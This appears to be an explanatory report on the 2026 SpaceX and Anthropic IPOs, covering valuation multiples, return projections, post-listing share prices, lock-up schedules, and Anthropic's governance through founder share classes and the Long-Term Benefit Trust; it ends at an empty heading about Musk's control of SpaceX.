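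### Where does SpaceX make its money?

In 2025 Starlink's division earned $4.4 billion, with an operating margin of 39%. For every dollar of revenue, the rocket business lost 17 cents and the AI business lost two dollars.

Starlink's profits can't explain much of SpaceX's price. At 40 times its 2025 operating profit, a generous price for most companies, Starlink would be worth $176 billion, a tenth of SpaceX's market value at the IPO. Even if its profit grew by 32% a year for five years, as fast as its revenue was growing before the IPO, it would be worth about $700 billion at the same multiple. Investors paid the remaining $1 trillion or so for rockets, AI and products that don't exist yet.

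Anthropic paid SpaceX's AI business about $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than all of that business's customers paid it in 2025. Those payments made up 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue for the quarter, so the total was roughly $14.5 billion, more than three-quarters of its revenue for all of 2025.

This makes the June price look better than it did at the time, when investors knew of only a much smaller Anthropic contract. But a dollar of revenue from renting out chips is worth less than a dollar from Starlink, because the chips are expensive and lose value quickly, and the agreements with Anthropic could end as early as spring 2027.

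### How much did investors pay for each dollar of revenue?

Dividing a company's value by its revenue gives a rough way to compare companies that don't have steady profits. The answer depends on which revenue and which value one uses:

| Revenue measure | Revenue ($ billion) | Market value ÷ revenue | Fully diluted value ÷ revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 12 months to September | about 35 | 31 | 43 |
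| Anthropic, third quarter × 4 | 68 | 16 | 22 |
| Anthropic, October run rate | 81 | 14 | 19 |
| SpaceX, 2025 | 18.7 | 95 | 99 |
| SpaceX, third quarter × 4 | about 58 | 31 | 32 |

In *Anthropic's $2tn IPO bet divides analysts*, Mawson (2026) put Anthropic's 12-month revenue at more than $6.6 million for each of its 5,300 employees.

Comparisons in the press often mix these measures. INDmoney's *Anthropic Valuation Hits $965 Billion* compared about 20 times revenue for Anthropic with more than 90 times for SpaceX, but it used run-rate revenue for Anthropic and the previous year's sales for SpaceX. With third-quarter revenue for both, the fully diluted multiples are 22 for Anthropic and 32 for SpaceX, a much smaller gap. Without Anthropic's payments, SpaceX's multiple would be about 49.

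AllMind noted before the IPO that a multiple is too high if it ignores the company's cash. Anthropic had about $250 billion in cash after the share sales, and subtracting it from the company's value lowers the multiple of run-rate revenue from 19 to 15. But Anthropic has already committed far more than $250 billion to compute, and adjusting for that would raise the multiple.

The other adjustment concerns sales through cloud companies. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and Amazon's share as an expense, whereas OpenAI has counted only its own share of comparable sales through Microsoft. INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch* quoted Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, who thought Anthropic wanted to file first partly to "set the agenda" for how such companies report their finances.

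Counting revenue OpenAI's way would probably raise the multiple only modestly. If the platforms' cuts are part of what Anthropic spends on sales, marketing and partnerships, and even if they made up all of that spending, the change would have lowered first-half revenue by only 19%. That would raise the multiple from 19 to about 23.

A company can trade at a lower multiple of revenue than other AI companies and still be overpriced. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* argued in the summer that even at $2 trillion, Anthropic would be valued at a smaller multiple of revenue than comparable stocks. That comparison is useful to an investor who has already decided to own AI stocks. But if the whole group is overpriced, the cheapest of them may be too. Revenue multiples also leave out profit margins, and a dollar of revenue is worth more to a company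 with high margins.

The finance professor Aswath Damodaran calls this kind of comparison pricing, as opposed to valuing a company by the cash it is likely to produce. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) expected the IPO to be based on pricing, with heavy use of measures such as the run rate.

### What would give a buyer 10% a year?

To earn 10% a year for ten years, someone who bought Anthropic at $83 needs the shares to reach about $215, assuming no dividends. A simple projection works backward from that price:

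1. At $215 a share, with 18 billion shares, the company would be worth $3.9 trillion.
2. If investors then pay 25 times annual profit, a fairly normal price for a large company that is still growing, Anthropic must earn $156 billion a year after tax.
3. If it keeps 25% of its revenue as profit, that takes revenue of $622 billion.
4. To get there from today's run rate of $81 billion, revenue must grow by 22.6% a year.

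Amazon and Walmart each had revenue of around $700 billion in their latest full years, so companies have reached $622 billion before. The profit would be larger than the roughly $132 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent, earned in 2025. Anthropic would have to become one of the most profitable companies in the world for its IPO investors to get the return that many people expect from ordinary stocks.

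I would question the margin assumption first, if only because Anthropic is so far from meeting it. Keeping 25% of revenue after tax requires an operating margin of roughly 32%, more than twice the adjusted third-quarter margin of 15%. The table changes only the margin. Its second column shows how fast revenue would have to grow at each margin for a 10% return, and the last two show what happens if revenue still grows by 22.6%.

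| Profit after tax, as a share of revenue | Growth needed for a 10% return | Yearly return at $83 if growth is 22.6% | Price that would give 10% if growth is 22.6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 29.1% | 4.5% | $50 |
| 25% | 22.6% | 10.0% | $83 |
| 35% | 18.6% | 13.8% | $116 |

An investor who expects a 15% margin should therefore pay $50, and one who expects 35% could pay $116, even if they agree about everything else. The projection also assumes that Anthropic issues no new shares. If the number of shares grew by 2% a year, revenue would have to grow by about 25% a year instead.

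The same method gives a less favorable result for SpaceX. A buyer at $135 a share would need SpaceX's revenue to reach about $770 billion after ten years, which means growth of 29% a year from the third-quarter rate. If the starting figure excluded Anthropic's payments, the required growth would be 35% a year.

The finance professor Ludovic Phalippou thinks such exercises are mostly pointless. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he joked that the difference between a $1 trillion and a $1.5 trillion valuation probably comes down to whether one assumes permanent growth of 3% or 3.5%. But for an investor who wants 10% a year, that change raises the value of the distant profits by only about 8%.

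But his broader point, that the inputs matter more than the mathematics, is hard to dispute, because a plausible change in the margin moves the price by $33 in either direction. The projection shows what a buyer has to believe to justify paying $83, but it can't establish that $83 was the right price.

### Will growth last?

The best argument for the price is that Anthropic could justify it while growing much more slowly than it has so far. A report carried by Euronext said the valuation depended on revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. Reaching the middle of that range would take growth of about 70% a year from October's run rate. After that, growth of about 15% a year would be enough to reach the $622 billion in the projection.

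The growth in large customers gives this some support. At the end of September, 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. About 1,900 of them had spent at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million. Mawson reported that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had spent at least $100,000.

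Rijo also reported a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the same customers had spent a year earlier. They apparently found Claude useful enough to buy a lot more of it. But growth that fast can't continue for long, because a customer that went from $1 million to $9 million would have to spend $81 million next year to repeat it.

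The customer counts also don't show how much of the roughly $35 billion in revenue came from a few very large buyers. If each of the 11,900 customers had spent only the minimum for its group, together they would have provided about $5 billion. The rest came from spending above those minimums and from smaller customers and subscribers.

In the report that Euronext carried, investment manager David Merkel accepted that Anthropic could reach $2 trillion but added, "I just wonder if it would stay there over time." His concern is reasonable for any company whose price depends on years of rapid growth, because one weak quarter can change investors' expectations for every later quarter. The counterargument is that the IPO price was 25% below $2 trillion, so it already allowed for some disappointment.

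Mowshowitz blamed the slower third quarter mainly on Anthropic's products. Users disliked several of its Opus models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Growth held steady in October, which is better than a further slowdown but not yet the pickup he expected.

Some forecasts focused more on demand for the stock than on the business. *An early Anthropic backer predicts a $2.4 trillion IPO pop, topping SpaceX* (Tully, 2026) quoted a venture capitalist who expected people to feel they had to own the stock. An early backer benefits if others believe this, but the prediction gives buyers no reason to expect higher profits from the company.

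### Will the best models keep their advantage?

Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, an investment firm that invested in Anthropic before the IPO, accepts that there will be other models but argues that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier," according to AsiaOne. A company using an AI agent to write important software may be willing to pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, because an engineer's time costs far more than the model.

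The main threat to this is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer for each use. For routine work such as sorting documents, a company may not need the best model. AsiaOne cited a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini in which 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year, as AI costs exceeded their budgets.

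Singlehurst would presumably reply that new frontier models keep creating work that cheaper models can't do. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year when open-weight models were already widely available, so those models don't prevent rapid growth. They may still limit what Anthropic can charge for older or simpler uses. The survey measured companies' plans, which they don't always carry out.

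His thesis also implies a risk for Anthropic's shareholders. If the best model gets most of the value, Anthropic loses a lot whenever another company has it. AsiaOne reported September data from Ramp, which handles corporate expenses, showing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received about 13% of Ramp customers' AI spending and Claude Fable about 8%. These are shares for single models, so they don't show which company sold more overall, but they suggest that large customers are willing to buy from whichever developer is ahead.

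Falling prices could hurt even a company that stays ahead. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment data firm PitchBook, argued in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that Anthropic can cope if usage grows faster than prices fall. Usage has done so thus far. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, so lower prices explain only a small part of the slowdown.

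List prices can also overstate how much cheaper the models have become. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. AllMind noted that recent Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens. If the price per token fell by a third, a customer's bill for the same text would fall by only 13%.

### Can Anthropic keep enough of its revenue?

New Constructs, an investment research firm run by David Trainer, made the harshest case against Anthropic's price. *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) reported the firm's view that Anthropic would have to earn twice Nvidia's profits by 2035 to justify a value of $2 trillion. The firm suggested that Anthropic might be worth only $144 billion.

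The profit comparison is a useful warning, although the bar it sets would be about 25% lower at the $1.5 trillion valuation investors paid. The $144 billion estimate is much harder to accept. Anthropic has $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so the estimate leaves about $12 billion for the rest of the business, less than one quarter's revenue. That would make sense only if its compute contracts were likely to cost more than they brought in.

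A fall in demand could hurt Anthropic's finances because its compute bills are largely fixed. Usage-based sales provided 80% of first-half revenue, Franzen reported, and many customers have made no long-term commitment.

Anthropic has responded to worries about margins by saying that its most expensive compute is temporary. If the $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter had cost a third less, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion instead of a loss, but its operating margin would still have been under 7%. Most of the increase to 32% would have to come from other savings, such as more efficient models, or from revenue growing faster than staff and training costs.

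Replacing the short-term compute also depends on new data centers opening on time. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes wanted to know how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under construction and what late projects would cost it. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, had nevertheless scored the company 8.2 out of 10 for business quality, compared with 4.8 for OpenAI. He left open whether the prospectus would justify even its May valuation.

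Some of Anthropic's largest customers may also stop needing it. Meta, one of these customers, has been trying to use Claude less as it develops its own AI, AsiaOne reported. A customer that can build a good model has reason to do so once its bill gets large enough, and Anthropic would still have to pay for any compute it had already committed to buying.

But few companies can do what Meta is doing, because training a competitive model takes billions of dollars and scarce researchers. A bank or retailer with a large Claude bill is more likely to switch to another supplier or an open-weight model. Losing Meta would probably hurt Anthropic for a few quarters, but it would be worse if Anthropic could no longer charge customers like banks more than its rivals do, because the projected 25% margin depends on those higher prices.

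## How have the shares traded since?

Anthropic's shares closed at $121.04 on December 3, 46% above their offering price, and apparently gained another 4% the next day. SpaceX's shares were probably in the low $130s at the start of December, slightly below the $135 investors paid in June. Both prices have swung so widely that an investor's gain or loss depends mostly on the day they bought.

### The first day

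| | SpaceX, June 12 | Anthropic, November 19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offering price | $135 | $83 |
| First trade | $150 | $111.50 |
| Closing price | $161.11 | $97.17 |
| Gain on the offering price | 19% | 17% |
| Gain × shares sold | $14.5 billion | $13.9 billion |
| The same, with the banks' extra shares | $16.7 billion | $16.0 billion |

SpaceX's closing price comes from HNGN's *SpaceX rose 19% in its Nasdaq debut* (2026), and *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (Ruwitch, NPR, 2026) reports the same percentage gain. Anthropic's opening price comes from Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and its closing price from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026).

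The first-day gains were similar, but SpaceX rose another 7% after its first trade while Anthropic fell 13%. Investors who bought Anthropic at the opening price had lost money by the end of the day, although those who bought in the IPO were up 17%.

On Anthropic's first day of trading, the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.5% just after the opening (Dina, 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*), but the major US indexes closed at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic's staff could also sell some of their shares that day, which may have added to the selling pressure.

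### Did the sellers give up $14 billion each?

Finance researchers call the first-day gain per share multiplied by the number of shares sold "money left on the table." On this view, investors were willing to pay $97.17 a share for Anthropic, so selling at $83 gave them $13.9 billion that could have gone to the company and its founders, about 25 times the banks' fees. The seven companies in the private placement gained another $4.4 billion on paper, which the usual calculation excludes.

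Critics such as the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have long argued that banks deliberately set IPO prices too low. The banks deal with fund managers every week but with each listing company only once, so they have a reason to favor the funds.

Defenders of the practice reply that a company selling 980 million shares at once can't expect to get the closing price for all of them. In 1986, the economist Kevin Rock also offered a theory of why even an honest bank would set a low price. Well-informed investors order heavily in good offerings and avoid bad ones, so ordinary investors get most of their shares in the bad ones. They'll keep buying only if IPOs are underpriced on average. This could matter to companies that set aside a fifth of their stock for individuals.

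Anthropic's shares reportedly fell to $73.85 the following week, which supports the defenders. Investors who had paid $97.17 would have been down 24%, and those who had paid $83 would have been down 11%. SpaceX's trading supports the critics more, because its shares stayed above $135 for about a month, though they were below that price by mid-July.

The cost to existing shareholders was also smaller than the $14 billion figure makes it seem. If Anthropic had sold its stock at $97.17, it could have raised the same $81.3 billion with 143 million fewer shares, about 1% of the company. For SpaceX, the difference would have been 90 million shares, or 0.7%. Still, both companies probably could have charged somewhat more.

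### SpaceX since June

| Date | Share price | Likely or reported cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-June, peak | $225 | Publicity and few shares to buy |
| July 16 | about $133 | Fading excitement, doubts about profits |
| August 5, early trading | about $108 | Probably the first quarterly results |
| October 28 | about $145 | Unclear |
| November 20, morning | $131.16 | Expensive chip-backed debt and the fall in AI stocks |
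| November 30 | up more than 3% | Reports of a merger with Tesla |

At $225 a share, SpaceX was worth almost $3 trillion. A lower figure for its peak value, about $2.64 trillion, equals about $200 a share and is probably based on a closing price. ABC News' *Why has SpaceX stock continued to fall?* (2026) reported that the stock had risen 66% from its offering price in four days.

Nothing SpaceX announced that week could justify another $1.2 trillion of value. Dominic Pappalardo of Morningstar Wealth told ABC News that only about 5% of the shares were on the market, so buyers were competing for a limited supply. As SpaceX dropped out of the headlines, some of that demand went away and the price fell with it. The decline continued even after SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 in July.

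The early August fall was the steepest of these moves, and it came just after SpaceX reported its first results as a listed company. The Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 said in a headline that the shares fell nearly 13% shortly after the opening, losing $210 billion of market value, which implies a price of about $108. The results also triggered the first release of locked-up shares, so it's hard to separate investors' disappointment with the results from their fear of new sellers.

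By late October the shares were back at $145.23, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). The larger compute contract with Anthropic is one plausible reason. SpaceX's AI infrastructure and services brought in $7.60 billion in the third quarter, up 830% from a year earlier, and Anthropic paid about two-thirds of that.

The shares fell below $135 again in November. *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price* (Moadel, 2026) attributed the drop to two reports about how SpaceX finances its chips. Lenders had objected to sending their collateral into orbit, and SpaceX had to pay an unusually high yield on the largest part of a $32 billion bond sale. The second report matters more for the share price because SpaceX plans to borrow heavily, and higher interest reduces future profits.

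On November 30, 钛媒体's *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，Anthropic涨近16%* reported that Tesla and SpaceX were close to a merger agreement, which they might complete by early 2027. Both stocks rose more than 3%. SpaceX fell 0.3% the next day and gained over 1% on December 2. EconoTimes put its price at roughly $127 on November 27, so these moves would leave it a little below its offering price.

### Anthropic's first two weeks

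Anthropic's stock fell on its second day of trading, along with other AI stocks. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) described the early losses. *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) gave 8.5% as the day's loss, but it was published around noon in New York, so the final figure may have been different.

| Date | Share price | Change on the day |
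| --- | --- | --- |
| Week of November 23, low | $73.85 | |
| November 27, close | about $92 | +11% |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | +16% |
| December 1, close | about $111 | +4% |
| December 3, close | $121.04 | +8% |
| December 4, close | about $126 | +4% |

The low is the least certain price in the table. It comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports. AiSeek also wrote that the shares first passed $100 on November 30, but they had opened at $111.50 on their first day. November 30 was their first close above $100. CNBC also reported that close, so it is better supported.

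The December 3 price is calculated from the next morning's price and percentage fall, as reported in 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). Adding up the daily gains since November 30 gives almost the same number.

The December 4 closing price comes from *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (商业侦探社, 2026), an AI-written article that put the gain at 4.1%. Its figures for Nvidia and the chip index are consistent with news agency reports, which is some reason to trust it. At $126 a share, Anthropic would be worth about $1.7 trillion on issued shares, close to SpaceX, and $2.3 trillion fully diluted, well ahead of it.

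The price was also still unstable that Friday. The shares reached $124.17 just after the opening, fell to $114.44 by 9:47, and then apparently finished at a record. According to 商业侦探社, investors traded $21.6 billion of the stock that day, or roughly 180 million shares. That is about 16% of the shares Anthropic sold to the public.

商业侦探社 suggested that the rise came from the announcement that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 and from investors moving money from chipmakers to companies that sell AI models. The announcement came on December 3, after the much larger gains of November 27 and 30, so it can't explain them. Most AI stocks rose on those two days, but Anthropic rose several times as much as the market.

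The second reason has applied more than once. On November 25, shares in companies that build AI infrastructure fell while Anthropic's closed higher (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). Anthropic buys compute, so a glut of chips would hurt it less than its suppliers, at least on compute it hasn't already committed to buying. Anthropic may also be taking customers from OpenAI, whose run-rate revenue has barely changed in two months, while Anthropic's grew by $10 billion in October.

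Assuming a 25% profit margin, a buyer at $83 needed revenue to grow by about 23% a year for ten years to earn a 10% return. A buyer at $121 needs growth of about 27% a year, which leaves less room for disappointment. The price has also passed the average target of about $116 that Dina reported for the first five analysts to recommend the stock, though one of them, Needham, expected $150.

### When can the other shareholders sell?

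The two public offerings put 1.8 billion shares on the market. Existing holders and the placement investors have about 24 billion more, and lock-ups and resale rules limit when they can sell most of them.

Anthropic let its staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day, Dina reported. For every billion shares that staff owned, this freed 100 million, equal to about 9% of the public offering. Companies often allow an early sale because employees can owe a lot of tax when their stock awards turn into shares. An early sale also slightly reduces the number of shares released later.

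SpaceX's terms run from 180 days to more than a year. The dates below are counted from the evening each company set its price. The two Anthropic dates are estimates based on the customary 180 days and the SEC's usual six-month wait for unregistered shares, so Anthropic's contracts could differ.

| Expected date | Who can sell | Shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 8, 2026 | SpaceX holders with a 180-day lock-up | Part of about 12.5 billion |
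| Early 2027 | SpaceX holders with longer lock-ups, in stages | Part of the same 12.5 billion |
| About May 17, 2027 | Most other Anthropic holders | Up to 11.8 billion |
| About May 20, 2027 | The seven companies in Anthropic's placement | 313 million |
| June 12, 2027 | Elon Musk | Part of SpaceX's 12.5 billion |
| After second-quarter 2027 results | The last SpaceX holders | The rest |

The 12.5 billion includes Musk's 1.3 billion restricted shares, as well as shares that holders were free to sell from August.

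The next test for the shares comes on December 8, when more of them become tradable. Even if only one billion do, that would be about 1.6 times as many as SpaceX sold in its IPO. Investors also expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates at a meeting that begins that day.

Shareholders who are free to sell may choose not to, and the release date has been public since June. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka studied 1,948 lock-ups in a 2001 paper and found that prices fell by about 1.5% around the release, while trading volume rose by 40% and stayed higher. SpaceX's shares might fall further, because its float was unusually small and many of its early investors have very large gains. But a crash on the day seems unlikely, since traders who expected one would already have sold.

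### Did the listings pull money out of other AI stocks?

Anthropic listed during a bad autumn for the industry. In November the Philadelphia index of chip stocks fell 11.7%, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 3.8%. On December 4 the Nasdaq fell another 2.4% to 24,187 and Nvidia lost 7.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

The immediate causes that day were reports that Nvidia would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing and that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its internal target. Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) described a deeper worry that AI may never earn enough to repay what companies are spending on chips and data centers. High interest rates add to this worry because investors have less reason to wait a decade for a company's profits when ten-year government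 bonds pay 5%.

Some investors blame the listings. Funds needed cash to buy $93.5 billion of Anthropic's stock, and many could have raised it by selling other AI shares. The argument is reasonable, if incomplete, and index funds will do the same when Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100.

But the amounts are too small to explain much of the fall. All US shares together are worth roughly $70 trillion. The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that each dollar moving into or out of the stock market changes its total value by about five dollars, a high estimate for the field. Even if every dollar for Anthropic's IPO came from selling other US stocks, that would lower their value by about $470 billion, or 0.7%. The website 24/7 Wall St. reported that AI stocks had lost $5 trillion in three weeks by November 3, more than two weeks before Anthropic's IPO.

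Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. The filing lifted AI stocks and the market headed for its best day in a month, as Reuters' *Wall St looks for best day in month* (2026) reported. If investors had feared a shortage of cash, AI stocks should have dropped, because investors might have sold early to prepare for the offering. The evidence is imperfect, because Amazon and Google each own about 14% or 15% of Anthropic and gain when its value rises. Still, investors seem to have cared more about what Anthropic's results meant for AI than about where the cash would come from.

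Anthropic's share price also affected other AI stocks. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) noted that many investors treated the listing as a measure of confidence in the whole industry, so a weak second day probably hurt those stocks more than any shortage of cash did.

OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 rather than straight after Anthropic, Stan reported, which will add to the supply of shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeds the supply. He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's shares have risen since then, which gives his claim some support. OpenAI's own results may be a harder problem, because investors can now compare them with those of a listed rival that is growing faster. A listing in mid-2027 could also coincide with the release of billions of SpaceX and Anthropic shares.

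### What usually happens after an IPO?

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, keeps the standard statistics on US IPOs. Since 1980 the average first-day gain has been about 19%, so SpaceX's and Anthropic's gains were almost exactly average. Anthropic's gain was low for a company that priced its shares above the planned range. In Ritter's data, such companies have gained about 50% on average.

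The first-day gains were extraordinary only in dollar terms. In 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom, first-day gains averaged 71%, and 476 companies together left about $37 billion on the table. SpaceX and Anthropic together left $28 billion, or $33 billion including the banks' extra shares.

Later returns have been worse. Over the three years after the first day's close, the average IPO has trailed the overall market by nearly 20 percentage points. If the market rose 30%, the average new stock would have gained about 10%. A common explanation is that the most optimistic investors set the early price, which falls as results come in and more shares become available. SpaceX's first two months fit this description well.

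But Ritter's average weights every company equally, and most of them were small. Anthropic's IPO was several hundred times the size of a typical one. Companies with little revenue account for much of the poor record, while the returns of those with large sales before their IPO have been much closer to the market's. This gives some reason for optimism about two companies with tens of billions in annual revenue, although neither makes a reliable profit yet.

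Earlier large IPOs don't settle the matter either. Facebook lost more than half its value within four months of its 2012 IPO, but finished its third year at about twice its offering price. Three years after its 2019 IPO, Uber had lost almost half its value. SpaceX and Anthropic also aren't independent cases, because both depend on demand for AI and one accounts for about a third of the other's revenue.

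## Who controls the companies now?

Public shareholders can't outvote the people who control either company. At Anthropic, the seven founders together decide most shareholder votes, and a trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. At SpaceX, Elon Musk holds about 82% of the votes and can choose the whole board. Investors who disagree can sell their shares, vote against a decision or sometimes sue, though suing is much harder at SpaceX.

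### What each Anthropic share carries

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public could buy only Class A.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
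| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the three directors the trust doesn't elect. Issuing more Class A stock can't dilute the founders' 50.1%. Anthropic warned buyers that they generally wouldn't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote," as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

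The one exception is that if the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so Class A holders would decide. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, therefore need two of the other five founders (Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah) to control a vote.

The founders' control of Anthropic ends once the number of them still at the company has been below three for 90 days. It has no time limit, so it could last for decades, and if only three founders were left, two of them could direct the majority vote. They also don't need to keep most of their shares. Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares before the IPO, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. Lichtenberg reported that they could give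 away 98% and still keep control.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms after the founders' control ends. Each year, shareholders could then replace only some of the directors they elect, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic's stock but have no general vote. If they sold to an unaffiliated buyer, their Class N shares would become Class A, which would spread the same 49.9% over more shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that suppliers have other rights through their contracts, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing. Zinner did not find that those rights alone were evidence that suppliers had used them to pressure the company.

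### Who sits on the trust?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, one of them empty at the time of the IPO. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Another trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

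Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. Public shareholders do not vote on trustees.

Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law program on AI at the University of Texas, thought this could protect the company's mission but also gave reason to question the trustees' independence. In Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), he called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

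Trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) explained in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Their main power is choosing directors. Their choices include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan.

In early October, the trust's fourth board seat had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left the trust's directors with three of the six occupied seats. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. A long vacancy can therefore give the founders more influence than the formal structure suggests. The trust can mostly solve this itself by filling its seats, though according to Zinner, one of the four needs an additional approval.

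### Could another company buy Anthropic?

Suppose a technology company offers $200 for every Anthropic share. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, a merger normally needs approval from the board and then from shareholders with a majority of the votes. The trust's directors could reject the offer in the board vote, and the founders could reject it in the shareholder vote.

If the buyer instead approached shareholders directly and bought every Class A and Class N share, it would still have only 49.9% of the general vote and couldn't elect most of the board. A takeover therefore needs the consent of both the founders and the board, most of whose members the trust chooses. Public shareholders probably couldn't stop a sale that both supported.

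The Class F share gives the founders no part of the sale price, so they would be paid only for their ordinary shares. This removes one common worry about controlling shareholders, which is that they will sell their extra votes at a premium other investors don't get.

### Could the board remove Dario Amodei?

The board can dismiss the chief executive, so the trust's four directors could remove Amodei even if the other three objected. While one of the trust's seats is empty, its three directors might need another director's vote. The trustees can't fire him themselves, but they can replace directors who refuse to. Shareholders have no direct vote. The founders control three seats, so they could still keep him as a director.

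The legal power to remove a chief executive may not be enough. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Employees threatened to quit and investors put pressure on the company. Four days later, Altman was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Anthropic's employees could also threaten to quit if the trust's directors removed its chief executive, so the directors would need to persuade enough of them that the decision was right.

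### Who can change the trust?

According to Mowshowitz, the trust's power over the board has no expiration date, but the founders can overrule the trust together with employees, who vote through their Class E shares. On this reading, neither group alone can change the trust without its consent, nor can public investors on their own. Stokel-Walker also reported that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties.

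Outside investors apparently had more power over the trust before the IPO. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. But loops found no such power in Anthropic's charter and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. Converting the trust's special shares into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes.

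Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed four days before the prospectus came out. That secrecy was a weakness, because outsiders can't judge how independent a body is without knowing who can overrule it. The prospectus disclosed some of the terms, including how trustees are appointed.

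### What does public benefit status require?

Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests, the company's stated purpose, and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight to give each one. A director generally meets this duty by making an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

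When an ordinary Delaware company sells control for cash, its directors generally have to seek the best price. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors could take a lower offer from a buyer they trusted more, or decline to sell. The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public benefit.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic the minimum is $2 million, or about 16,500 shares at the December 3 closing price. A pension fund could easily meet it, and so could a group of individual investors.

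Someone harmed by Claude couldn't use this duty to sue, although other laws might help. The trust can replace directors, but it probably couldn't sue either, because it owns only one share with no economic value. The duty therefore does more to protect directors who want to put the mission ahead of profit than to force reluctant ones to do so. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of this status.

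### How does Musk control SpaceX?

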